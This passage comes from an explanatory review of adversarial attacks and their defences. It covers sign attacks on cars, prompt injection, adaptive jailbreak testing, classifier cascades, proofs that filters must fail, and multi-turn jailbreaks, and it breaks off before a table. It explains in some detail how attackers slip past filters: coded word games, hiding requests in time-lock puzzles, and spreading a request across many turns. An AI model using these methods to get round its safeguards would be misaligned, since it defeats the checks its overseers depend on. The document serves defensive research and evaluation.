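The same memory makes false signs easier to plant, because the attacker has to fool the car only once. The chance of doing so at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *f*<sub>m</sub>). With five looks and a 50% chance at each, an attacker hides a real sign about 3% of the time and plants a false one about 97% of the time. The estimates for the 2019 method, tried on research models it was not designed for, were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for planting. Wang and colleagues did not try false signs on the four cars, so their low success rate does not apply to planting, which this design should make easier. They also did not test attacks that change one sign into another, so their result does not contradict the one from 2019.

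Memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed, because the car that missed stop signs had the feature and the one car without it resisted every attack. The formula also treats each look as an independent chance, but attacks on the real cars either succeeded completely or failed completely, which suggests that a pattern either works on a given system or doesn't.

For the three cars with memory, the test's low speed may have made the attack harder than it would be on an ordinary street. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. At that speed, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with a little over two seconds at 30 mph. By the study's formula, if the car checks for the sign once per second, an attack with a 90% chance of success on each check would hide the sign on about 25% of slow approaches and 81% of fast ones.

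Even this study measured only whether the sign appeared on the car's display, not what the car did. If the car misses a stop sign, a crash follows only if the driver also misses it and something is crossing the car's path.

### What simulation, bench and road tests can establish

In a simulation, researchers can give a system any false reading and follow the error from stage to stage. This is the best way to find out which stage would have stopped it, and it puts nobody at risk. The result applies only if an attacker could produce that reading. Khan, Islam and Hasan note that simulators built for developing cars do not model the physics of such attacks well, for example how weather weakens a signal or how a sensor behaves when overloaded. Recorded data is also limited because the car has already driven its route. It cannot brake for a false obstacle, so researchers cannot see how braking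 would have changed the next frame.

Researchers have used computers to work out the ideal pattern of false points for several lidar attacks, but nobody knows how reliably an attacker could reproduce these patterns. The attacks still need a bench test, in which a real sensor receives the false signal. The sensor in a bench test is not connected to a tracker or planner, so even a successful attack leaves those later stages untested.

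Only tests on complete vehicles include the parts that outsiders do not know about, and Wang and colleagues discovered the memory feature through such testing. Of the 48 studies that Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed, 15 included real-world testing, and fewer did so in varied weather. Three runs with each sign took Wang and colleagues more than two hours per car. They estimated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the sunlight would change and spoil the comparison. Three failures out of three are weak evidence by themselves, since an attack that works 63% of the time would fail three times in a row in about one case in 20. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence that these attacks do not carry over in general. Because the software is closed, the researchers could only speculate about why one car lost its stop signs but kept its speed limits.

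## Tests of model and output filters against attackers who adapt

Even when the picture is accurate and permission was properly granted, the museum guide's model still has to decide what to do with its input. The picture may include a card with small print addressed to AI assistants, and the question may come from a child who wants the answers to the treasure hunt. Developers' four main defences are instructions, safety training, input filters and output filters.

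Instructions are the easiest defense to add. The developer can write them in the system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation starts and which might tell it to keep the answers secret. *Spotlighting* puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last. Safety training uses examples of attacks to change the model itself, while filters check its input and output.

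Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, point out that a language model has no separate channel for instructions. The system prompt, the visitor's question and the small print on the card reach it as one sequence of text. Markers and training make the model more likely to treat the small print as something to describe, but they cannot guarantee that the model won't follow it as an instruction.

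### What a fixed list of attacks measures

Developers often test a defence by running a published list of attacks with and without it and reporting how far the success rate falls. But an attacker needs only one input that gets the forbidden result, and that input need not be on the list. A defence can therefore reduce the measured success rate to zero and still barely hinder a patient attacker.

Lists of harmful requests also go out of date. Bayoumi and colleagues began with two well-known lists, but their small test models refused nearly all the requests without any added defence. The requests succeeded only 0.7% and 2.2% of the time, so even a useless defence would have looked excellent.

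They switched to 300 harder requests and an attacker who could try again. A second small language model wrote an attack, read the reply, learned that the attempt had failed and revised it, up to ten times per request. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model:

| Defence | Success with a fixed list | Success with up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Reminder of safety rules | 23.3% | 60.3% |
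| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% |

The layered defence combines spotlighting and the reminder with a check in which the model rereads its own answer outside the conversation. It was the strongest option in both tests, but it also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on a Llama model. On the Llama model, testing with the fixed list also put two of the defences in the wrong order, which could have led a developer to choose the weaker one.

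Most of the increase on Qwen came from repeated attempts rather than from reading the replies. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who learned only that each attempt had failed still got 41 past the layered defence. But the attempts were not independent. If each had a separate 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 64% of the time, well above the observed 45%. Some requests got through easily while others failed on all ten attempts, so a defender can't calculate the effect of repeated attempts from a single-attempt score.

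### Twelve defences attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran the broadest test of this kind in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked each of 12 published defences with methods they thought likely to beat it. Each method repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the results, and keeps and revises the promising attempts.

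The researchers used four kinds of attacker. Gradient methods need access to a model's internal calculations, which they use to estimate which changes of wording would help the attack. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. Search methods have a language model rewrite the best attempts so far. The fourth kind was human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

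Attack success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found rates near zero. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had limited a standard set of attacks to success rates as low as 1%, but the search attack succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Another trained defence, Circuit Breakers, failed on every request in the test.

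The table shows some of the results on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent handles things like email, calendars and messages. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Search attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
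| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

PIGuard did best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such a filter would keep its advantage if its makers tuned it to a tolerable rate of false alarms. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search attack succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. The search attack succeeded about as often against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence (75%) as against Gemini with PIGuard (71%), so a developer may gain as much from changing the model as from adding a filter.

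Many of the successful attack texts resembled routine office notices, and nothing in their wording showed that an outsider had written them. A stricter filter would have blocked genuine notices too. To separate the two, a filter would need information about where each text came from.

Some defences instead rely on attackers not knowing how they work. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless substitute. If the same action appears in both runs, the instruction behind it probably came from content the agent read, not from the user. On a Llama model, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. Security engineers normally assume that attackers know the design, because designs leak and researchers publish them.

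People and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries for each. The human figure pools everyone who tried a scenario, often hundreds of people, so it does not show that a typical person beats the search. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

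Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted content, because the design itself would have made their attacks fail in most of these scenarios. Their results therefore apply to defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack.

### Whether the attackers had too much help

A defender might object that few criminals have such resources. The search attack used a large commercial model to write its attempts, and when it targeted a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A real service would return only an answer or a refusal, and might suspend the account after twenty suspicious requests.

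Successful searches needed few queries, however, with a median between 13 and 110 depending on the model and the defence. The human competitors beat every filter without knowing whether a defence was present. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, which an outside attacker usually can't, but the blind attacker in Bayoumi and colleagues' experiment, a small model running on a consumer graphics card, had no such view.

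How well a defense appears to perform in the competition also depends on what researchers count. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of human submissions that worked from 11.1% to 0.4%. Because some still worked, MELON failed the test, but attackers needed many more attempts, which could matter a great deal to a provider that watches for repeated failures. These percentages don't reliably measure a defense's strength, since each covers a single scenario and a changing group of participants. For example, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), although the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

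How much the budget matters also depends on where an attacker can practise. The person who plants the card beside the astrolabe does not learn how each visitor's guide responded, but he can install the same app at home, test photographs of different drafts, and plant only the one that works. Account suspensions would slow him down if the provider linked those attempts, but would not affect the card once it was in the museum.

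Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that can be broken with a few days of computing should not count as secure, but they still consider filters worth having. Filters are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, provided that developers don't assume the attacks a filter stops are representative of future attacks.

Newer models are harder to attack, though not immune. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks reused from a large public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Google DeepMind team then built an attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and build on one another's best attempts.

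They tried it on 100 invented scenarios in which the attacker tried to make the agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. The most robust model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries and in 66% when it had the full 320. Three leading open-weight models resisted in only 1% at the full budget. The attacker's ability also mattered. The 87% figure comes from using Gemini 4 Argon to attack itself, and smaller Gemini models almost never succeeded against it within 150 queries.

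These rates probably overstate the danger to users because the researchers had switched off the Gemini models' external filters, and because a model that obeys a harmless stray instruction might still refuse a harmful one. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, with Google's external defences switched on, a version of the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against the much weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash. That test allowed only 25 queries and used a different attacking model, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the filters.

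### Advice to defenders

Combined filters still need adaptive tests. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a pipeline with input and output filters on a set of very dangerous requests. Standard attacks succeeded on 0% of the requests, but an attack designed for pipelines succeeded on 71%.

Much of the advice from McKenzie and colleagues concerns information that a defence reveals to attackers. A service should not disclose which component blocked a request, and its refusals should look alike whether they come from a filter or from the model. Response times can also reveal which component blocked the request, so the service should run every stage even after an early one has flagged it. Developers should also restrict access to their filters and to closely related models, because an attacker can practise on a copy. Training a filter on private data, or building it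 from a model that is not public, would make this practice less useful. McKenzie and colleagues still recommend layered filters, since even their best attack did worse against the pipeline than an ordinary attack did against the unprotected model.

Nasr and colleagues ask researchers to try to break their own defences by hand, and then to make it easy for others to try. They advise companies to tell their human testers how the defence works. Automated attacks are a useful minimum test, but surviving them does not show that a defence is robust. The automatic judge that scores the attacks also needs checking, because an attacking model may learn to raise its score without breaking the defence. One of the team's models did this by repeating a phrase, so the team verified the successful attacks by hand.

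### Judging the answer together with the question

Separate input and output filters can miss an attack that is only apparent when the input and output are read together. Suppose the child proposes a word game in which "umbrella" stands for whatever the other children are looking for. An input filter may allow the game, since children often play word games. An output filter then receives only "The umbrella is behind the blue door", which contains nothing to flag.

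Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a gap in its *Constitutional Classifiers*, filters trained on examples that a model generates from written rules. The rules might allow help with chemistry homework but forbid help with chemical weapons. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the computation required. Later testing showed that attackers could still get past the filters by scattering a request among harmless material or having the model disguise its answer.

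Such tricks make the model's answers less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied two of them to a test of graduate-level science questions, and the model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Somebody using such tricks to get instructions for a weapon would therefore get less reliable instructions, but the difference between the two scores suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

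The researchers replaced the separate filters with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the request and then checks the answer against it as the model writes. This needed about 50% more computing. To compare the two systems, the company paid outside testers to look for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a serious failure when a method worked on more than five of the eight questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

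Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the separate filters, and 2 in 226,000 to the joint one. Per thousand queries, the rates are

13 / 695 ≈ 0.0187 and 2 / 226 ≈ 0.0088.

The joint filter's rate is less than half as high, but it rests on two events. Suppose both systems really failed at the same rate. The joint filter received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 failures would have had a 24.5% chance of falling on it. About 3.7 would be expected there, and the probability of two or fewer is

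0.755<sup>15</sup> + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755<sup>14</sup> + 105 × 0.245<sup>2</sup> × 0.755<sup>13</sup> ≈ 0.25.

Chance alone would therefore produce a difference at least this favourable to the joint filter about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for the joint filter's failure rate runs from roughly a twentieth to twice the other system's rate.

Even this calculation depends on failures being independent, but one skilled tester may find several related ones. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier work had found that the filters mattered more than the model behind them.

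Two later systems also judged the question and answer together. Adding their results gives 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and the same calculation then gives a probability of about 0.045. This is better evidence for joint judgement, but the later campaigns used different rewards and some different questions, and the filters had changed. The best reason to prefer the joint filter is still that it has the information needed to decode the word game.

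### Cheaper checks and fewer refusals

Running a large filter on every exchange takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed with a *cascade*, in which a lightweight filter checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better filter. The first filter can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

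A cascade can block only the attacks that its first stage flags. If the first stage flags a share *h* of attacks and the second blocks a share *c* of those, the cascade blocks a share *hc* of all attacks. An early version of Bayoumi and colleagues' layered defence had this problem because it applied its protection only to requests that a filter had marked as risky. The filter cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers then applied the protection to every request, whereas Cunningham and colleagues made the first stage very sensitive.

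The first stage of their final system is an *activation probe*. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For one open model of 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter.

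The probe has to classify an answer before it is complete, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with several innocent sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm.

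When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate filter examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In tests on recorded attacks, this combination did better than either component alone, partly because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate filters. During a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the filter. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, so it would have refused fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe sent. According to Anthropic, the system adds roughly 1% to computation.

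The published comparison is with the original system, which refused 0.38% of requests, so refusals fell from 3,800 to 500 per million. Not all of that improvement comes from the new design, because the researchers also rebuilt the older type of system, and that version had a refusal rate of 0.073% on real traffic. The exchange classifier and the first cascade had rates of 0.038% and 0.036%, both lower than the final system's. The final system's clearest advantage over them is that it needs less computing, about an eighth as much as the first cascade.

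Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious failure, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak, defined here as a method that gets all eight questions answered in at least half the usual detail. One failure is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. A 95% interval extends to 0.028 failures per thousand queries, which is above the rate measured for the old separate filters.

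A footnote in the paper gives another reason for caution. The reward programme had also found no universal jailbreak of the first cascade in 569,000 queries, but experts working outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Several hundred thousand queries from paid volunteers can therefore miss what a few specialists find, although the footnote concerns only that intermediate version and doesn't show that the final system has the same weakness.

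These filters still look much stronger than most of the 12 that Nasr and colleagues broke, although the two studies defined a successful attack differently. A tester here had to get detailed answers to most of eight questions with one method, while a prompt injection needs to cause only one wrong action. Prompt injections are also harder to recognize. Weapon instructions are dangerous in any context, but an email that tells an assistant to forward a file may be an attack or a normal request from a colleague, and even a better-trained filter would have to guess.

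### Limits that better training would not remove

Some researchers have tried to prove that filters must fail, however they are trained. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider an output filter that has to block forbidden meanings, not just forbidden words. Such a filter should also block a coded version of a forbidden text whenever the reader can decode it.

For any text that the filter forbids and any text that it allows, such as the sentence about the umbrella, some code turns the forbidden text into the allowed one. If the user may know that code, the filter must also block the sentence about the umbrella. The same argument applies to every other allowed text, so a consistent filter must block everything or nothing.

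The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user knows. Real models make mistakes with complicated codes, as the lower science scores under disguise suggest, though models that can run programs make fewer. The proof also covers only filters that check the output alone. A joint filter checks the request too, and if the user explained the code there, the filter has evidence that the proof leaves out.

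For input filters, Glukhov and colleagues use Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it behaves in a permitted way. Since a prompt can contain a program, no input filter can be right about every prompt. The theorem assumes machines with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but makers of antivirus software have long struggled with the practical version of the problem.

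The researchers conclude that developers should treat harmful output as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring, particularly because people can also split a forbidden request into permitted parts. The proof wouldn't apply to a system that allows only outputs approved in advance. A museum guide that plays 200 recorded answers can't reveal the treasure unless one of the recordings does, but it also can't answer questions the recordings don't cover, such as why an engraving is worn on one side.

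A narrow output check can still work well against practical attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from systems with nine different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code, applied to each answer before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is much easier to build than a filter for harmful meaning, because the developer knows exactly which secret to block. Glukhov and colleagues' argument implies that a check for the secret's exact text could still miss a coded version, so the result does not guarantee that the check would stop other attacks.

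Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that are weaker than the model they guard, as most are for reasons of cost. Their proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to create but slow to solve. A standard version asks for

*r*<sup>2<sup>*t*</sup></sup> mod *n*,

the remainder when a huge power of *r* is divided by *n*, where *n* is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can shorten the exponent and get the answer quickly. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square a number *t* times in a row, and extra computers do not help. An attacker could in theory lock a harmful request with such a puzzle and hide it in an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough time could solve the puzzle and act on the request, while a much faster filter could not distinguish the prompt from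 an ordinary one.

The theorem shows that there are models no such filter can protect, but not that Claude or Gemini is one of them. The proof uses an artificial model built to look for puzzles and follow the instructions inside them. The result also requires that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that the filter is significantly faster than the model and has no access to its internals. Ball and colleagues defend artificial examples by pointing to a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people had considered a theoretical curiosity until someone used it to steal over $60 million in 2016.

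The theorem does not cover activation probes, because they read the model's internal states, including any that the model computes after solving the puzzle. Experiments are needed to show whether a probe would recognise a harmful request in those states.

Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters that holds even when the filter is more powerful than the model. They define harm by an "oracle", a stand-in for the outside world that neither the model nor the filter can consult when the answer appears. They then construct a model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones. The construction again relies on hidden puzzles, but the same difficulty can arise without cryptography, as with the museum guide's directions to a staircase under repair.

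## Attacks spread over many turns

Filters that check a question together with its answer can decode a word game, but they may still miss a request spread over a whole conversation. When the child ruled out one room per question, only the full list of answers revealed the secret.

Some messages don't even make sense alone. If the child asks "And the one next to it?", a filter that reads one message at a time would need her earlier questions to know what "it" refers to. The model does have them, because a chat app normally sends the whole conversation with every new message. In symbols, the model's answer at turn *t* is

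*r*<sub>t</sub> = *M*(*q*<sub>t</sub>, *H*<sub>t−1</sub>),

where *q*<sub>t</sub> is the new message and *H*<sub>t−1</sub> is everything that came before it. A message filter computes only *F*(*q*<sub>t</sub>).

The history *H* includes the model's own answers, which affect what it does next. A model that has given four helpful answers on a subject may give a fifth that it would have refused at the start. An attacker may therefore seek an early answer only to make a later one easier to get.

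Many filters could use the conversation history but don't. In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) studied filtering services that sit between an app and a model. These services receive the full conversation with every request, but Corll found no published formula for combining the scores of separate messages without running another language model.

### Adding up small suspicions

Suppose a filter gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1, and the service blocks the conversation once the combined score reaches 0.5. The table uses invented scores to compare four ways of combining them.

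| Conversation | Highest score | Mean score | Running total | Running total, less 0.05 per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: 5 messages at 0.2 | 0.2, allowed | 0.2, allowed | Blocked at message 3 | Blocked at message 4 |
| Harmless: 40 messages at 0.02 | 0.02, allowed | 0.02, allowed | Blocked at message 25 | 0, allowed |

The mean of a conversation's message scores cannot exceed the highest score, so a detector that averages them never flags an attacker who keeps every message below the threshold. Corll proves that this also holds for averages that give later messages more weight. A running total catches the attack, but it also blocks any harmless conversation that goes on long enough, because few messages score exactly zero.

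The last column uses a method that engineers call a *cumulative sum*. It subtracts a small allowance *k* for each message and never lets the total fall below zero:

*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *s*<sub>t</sub> − *k*).

Ordinary conversation then adds nothing to the total, but harmless messages reduce it, so an attacker can pad the conversation with them. No formula can distinguish two conversations with the same scores, so a crime novelist whose five questions score 0.2 each gets the same treatment as an attacker with the same scores.

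Corll's own formula starts from the highest score and raises it according to the share of messages that look suspicious and the variety of reasons for suspicion. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of 10,066 harmless conversations, nearly all of them real chats with ChatGPT. Corll considers this good enough for production. But if one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, the formula would flag about 130 harmless conversations for every attack it caught.

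The attacks were also easy to recognise, since Corll had assembled almost all of them from known attack phrases. The formula caught nothing in two other collections, where the attackers used innocent wording. It scores each message for suspicious phrases, so if every message scores zero, the total is zero too. To catch attacks like these, a filter has to work out what the messages have in common.

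### How often conversations get past models

The best-known evidence comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), in which experienced testers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Up to three testers worked separately on each of 240 harmful tasks, for at most 30 minutes each and with no limit on messages. A human reviewer and then GPT-4o had to agree that an attack had succeeded.

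Human testers succeeded on 70.4% of the tasks against a defence called Cygnet, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. Against the other three defences, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message.

However, the study replaced both programs with people and single messages with conversations, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Li and colleagues urge caution about the comparison and suggest a future test that limits people to one message. The models and defences are also old.

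Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells AI security products, has tested much newer models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) covers 15 closed models from five companies. Each model received 2,006 single-message attacks and an average of about 470 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several messages. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Model | Single message | Several messages |
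|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The choice of model mattered more than the type of attack. Average success varied by only about ten percentage points among five families of multi-turn attack, but within each family the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was at least 79 points. Attack success against Grok was 88.3% with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on. In this mode, the model works through a problem before answering. Someone using an app built on Grok could not tell whether the developer had turned it on.

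Small differences in the table mean little. The roughly 470 attacks on each model came from fewer than 100 conversations, and attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. For a rate near 25%, the usual formula, which treats attacks as independent, gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. If every attack in a conversation had the same outcome, the margin would be nearly nine points. Conley and Chang also took their success labels from existing test records without rechecking them.

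In July, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline added that success rates had reached 88%. That figure is probably Grok's from the May report, where it covers many kinds of harmful request and isn't limited to five turns, so it shouldn't be read as the chance of getting weapons information from ChatGPT. The May study also tested models without the filters and instructions that companies add to finished products, and those filters are strongest on weapons.

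In an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks, with a maximum success rate of 92.78% against Mistral Large 2 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### Whether the turns themselves matter

A conversation gives an attacker both context to build on and more tries. If the guide refuses the child's third question, she can reword it and ask again. Evaluators should therefore compare a five-message conversation with five separate attempts, not with one.

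Cisco's figures allow a rough check of how much of the increase repetition could explain. If each multi-turn attack amounted to five independent tries at the single-message rate, Grok without reasoning would fail 88% of the time, almost exactly as measured. Claude Opus 4.5 would fail 10.5% of the time, against a measured 11.2%, and GPT-5.2 would fail 22% of the time, against 23.5%. Repetition could therefore account for nearly all of the increase for these three models. GPT-5.4 would fail 13% of the time, which would explain only about half of its increase.

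This probably overstates the effect of repetition, because Bayoumi and colleagues found that repeated attempts at the same request are not really independent. A more serious problem is that Cisco used different sets of attacks for its single-message and multi-turn tests. The success rate against Nova Lite fell from 63.6% for single-message attacks to 28.9% for multi-turn attacks. Extra turns should never make a capable attacker less successful, because an attacker with several messages can always open with the best single-message attack. The two columns must therefore differ in more than the number of turns.

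Repeating the same request can be a surprisingly effective attack. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model, 50 times each without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study with the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% with about as many tries. Many of the requests were not really harmful, so the 83% is weak evidence of danger. But given how well repetition did, a new attack should have to beat it before anyone credits the attack's design.

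Evidence also suggests that spreading an attack over several turns makes it more effective. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single messages with conversations of two to six turns that had the same harmful aims, allowing one attempt at each. The conversations exposed more weaknesses, and messages that were harmless alone became effective in sequence. However, one attempt at a conversation involves several messages, and an automated tool wrote the single-message versions, so a better tool might have narrowed the gap.

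A fair comparison would give both kinds of attacker the same goals, skill, knowledge and total number of messages, including those in abandoned conversations. It would also count successes in the same way and use the same judge. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared published multi-turn attacks with the number of turns, the retries and the judge held fixed, and their ranking changed substantially.

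Even the same judge can treat two attacks differently. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Conversations make this worse if the judge marks every answer. With a 2% chance of a false success on each answer, five harmless answers would produce at least one false success almost 10% of the time.

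Developers' response should depend on why multi-turn attacks work better. If attackers mostly benefit from extra tries, a service can count refusals and slow down or suspend users who get too many. If they benefit from the context built up in earlier turns, counting refusals won't help much, since a careful attacker may never trigger one. The service then needs a defence that reads the whole conversation.

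### Defences that read the whole conversation

In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present STREAM, a defence against multi-turn attacks. A small model reads the conversation and, if it finds signs of a harmful purpose, attaches a warning to the user's latest message. The main model then decides whether to answer. The small model learned from 2,177 conversations in which people had labelled the harmful intent of each turn, and from explanations written by a larger model.

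With GPT-4.1 as the main model, STREAM cut the average success rate of three multi-turn attacks from 83.3% to 40.7%. The best of five other moderators reached only 66.0%. But the average hides a large difference between attacks:

| Attack on GPT-4.1 | No defence | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 88% | 18% |
| ActorAttack | 62% | 14% |
| X-Teaming | 100% | 90% |

ActorAttack had also supplied some of STREAM's training conversations. X-Teaming, which uses several AI agents to plan and revise the attack, still nearly always worked. The attackers could react to the model's answers but knew nothing about the defence, so these figures don't measure what an attacker who had studied STREAM could do. With STREAM, GPT-4.1's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, perhaps because of needless warnings. Kuo and colleagues did not measure how often STREAM led the model to refuse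 harmless requests.

*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents G-Guard, which keeps a graph of the conversation. Each message is a point linked to the people, objects and ideas it mentions, so two messages that mention the same thing are connected even if many turns separate them. In the museum example, all the child's questions would link to rooms, and the rooms would link to one another. A graph neural network then classifies the latest message, with help from the most similar example in a database of labelled questions.

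G-Guard identified every harmful message in a test based on HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. Every method's accuracy on that test equalled the share of harmful messages it caught, which suggests that the test contained no harmless messages and that a filter that blocked everything would also have scored 100%.

A test based on another list, JailbreakBench, is more informative. G-Guard caught 79% of the harmful messages, and 75% of the messages it flagged were harmful. If the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, G-Guard wrongly flagged about 26% of the harmless ones, which is far too many for a public service. Without the database of examples, accuracy fell from 76% to 53%, little better than guessing. The database drew on the same lists as the tests, so some of its examples may have closely matched the test questions. All the attacks came from one method,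 and none adapted to G-Guard.

A defence that reads the conversation but not the answer the model is about to give may not be enough. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) describes TurnGate, which reads both and tries to block at the first turn where the answer would make the harm possible. In the museum, it would let the child's early questions through and withhold the answer that leaves only one room.

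Guida and colleagues use one small model to run four checks, which they call gates. The intent gate assesses what a full answer would let the user do. The context gate checks for false claims of authority, such as a visitor who says she is the guide's developer. The consistency gate checks the conversation for gradual escalation or a task split into parts, and the output gate checks the answer before delivery. Any one gate can block the response, since the system doesn't average the verdicts.

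They tested the gates on three sets of 50 multi-turn attacks against an open Mistral model. The table shows the share of attacks that produced at least one harmful answer.

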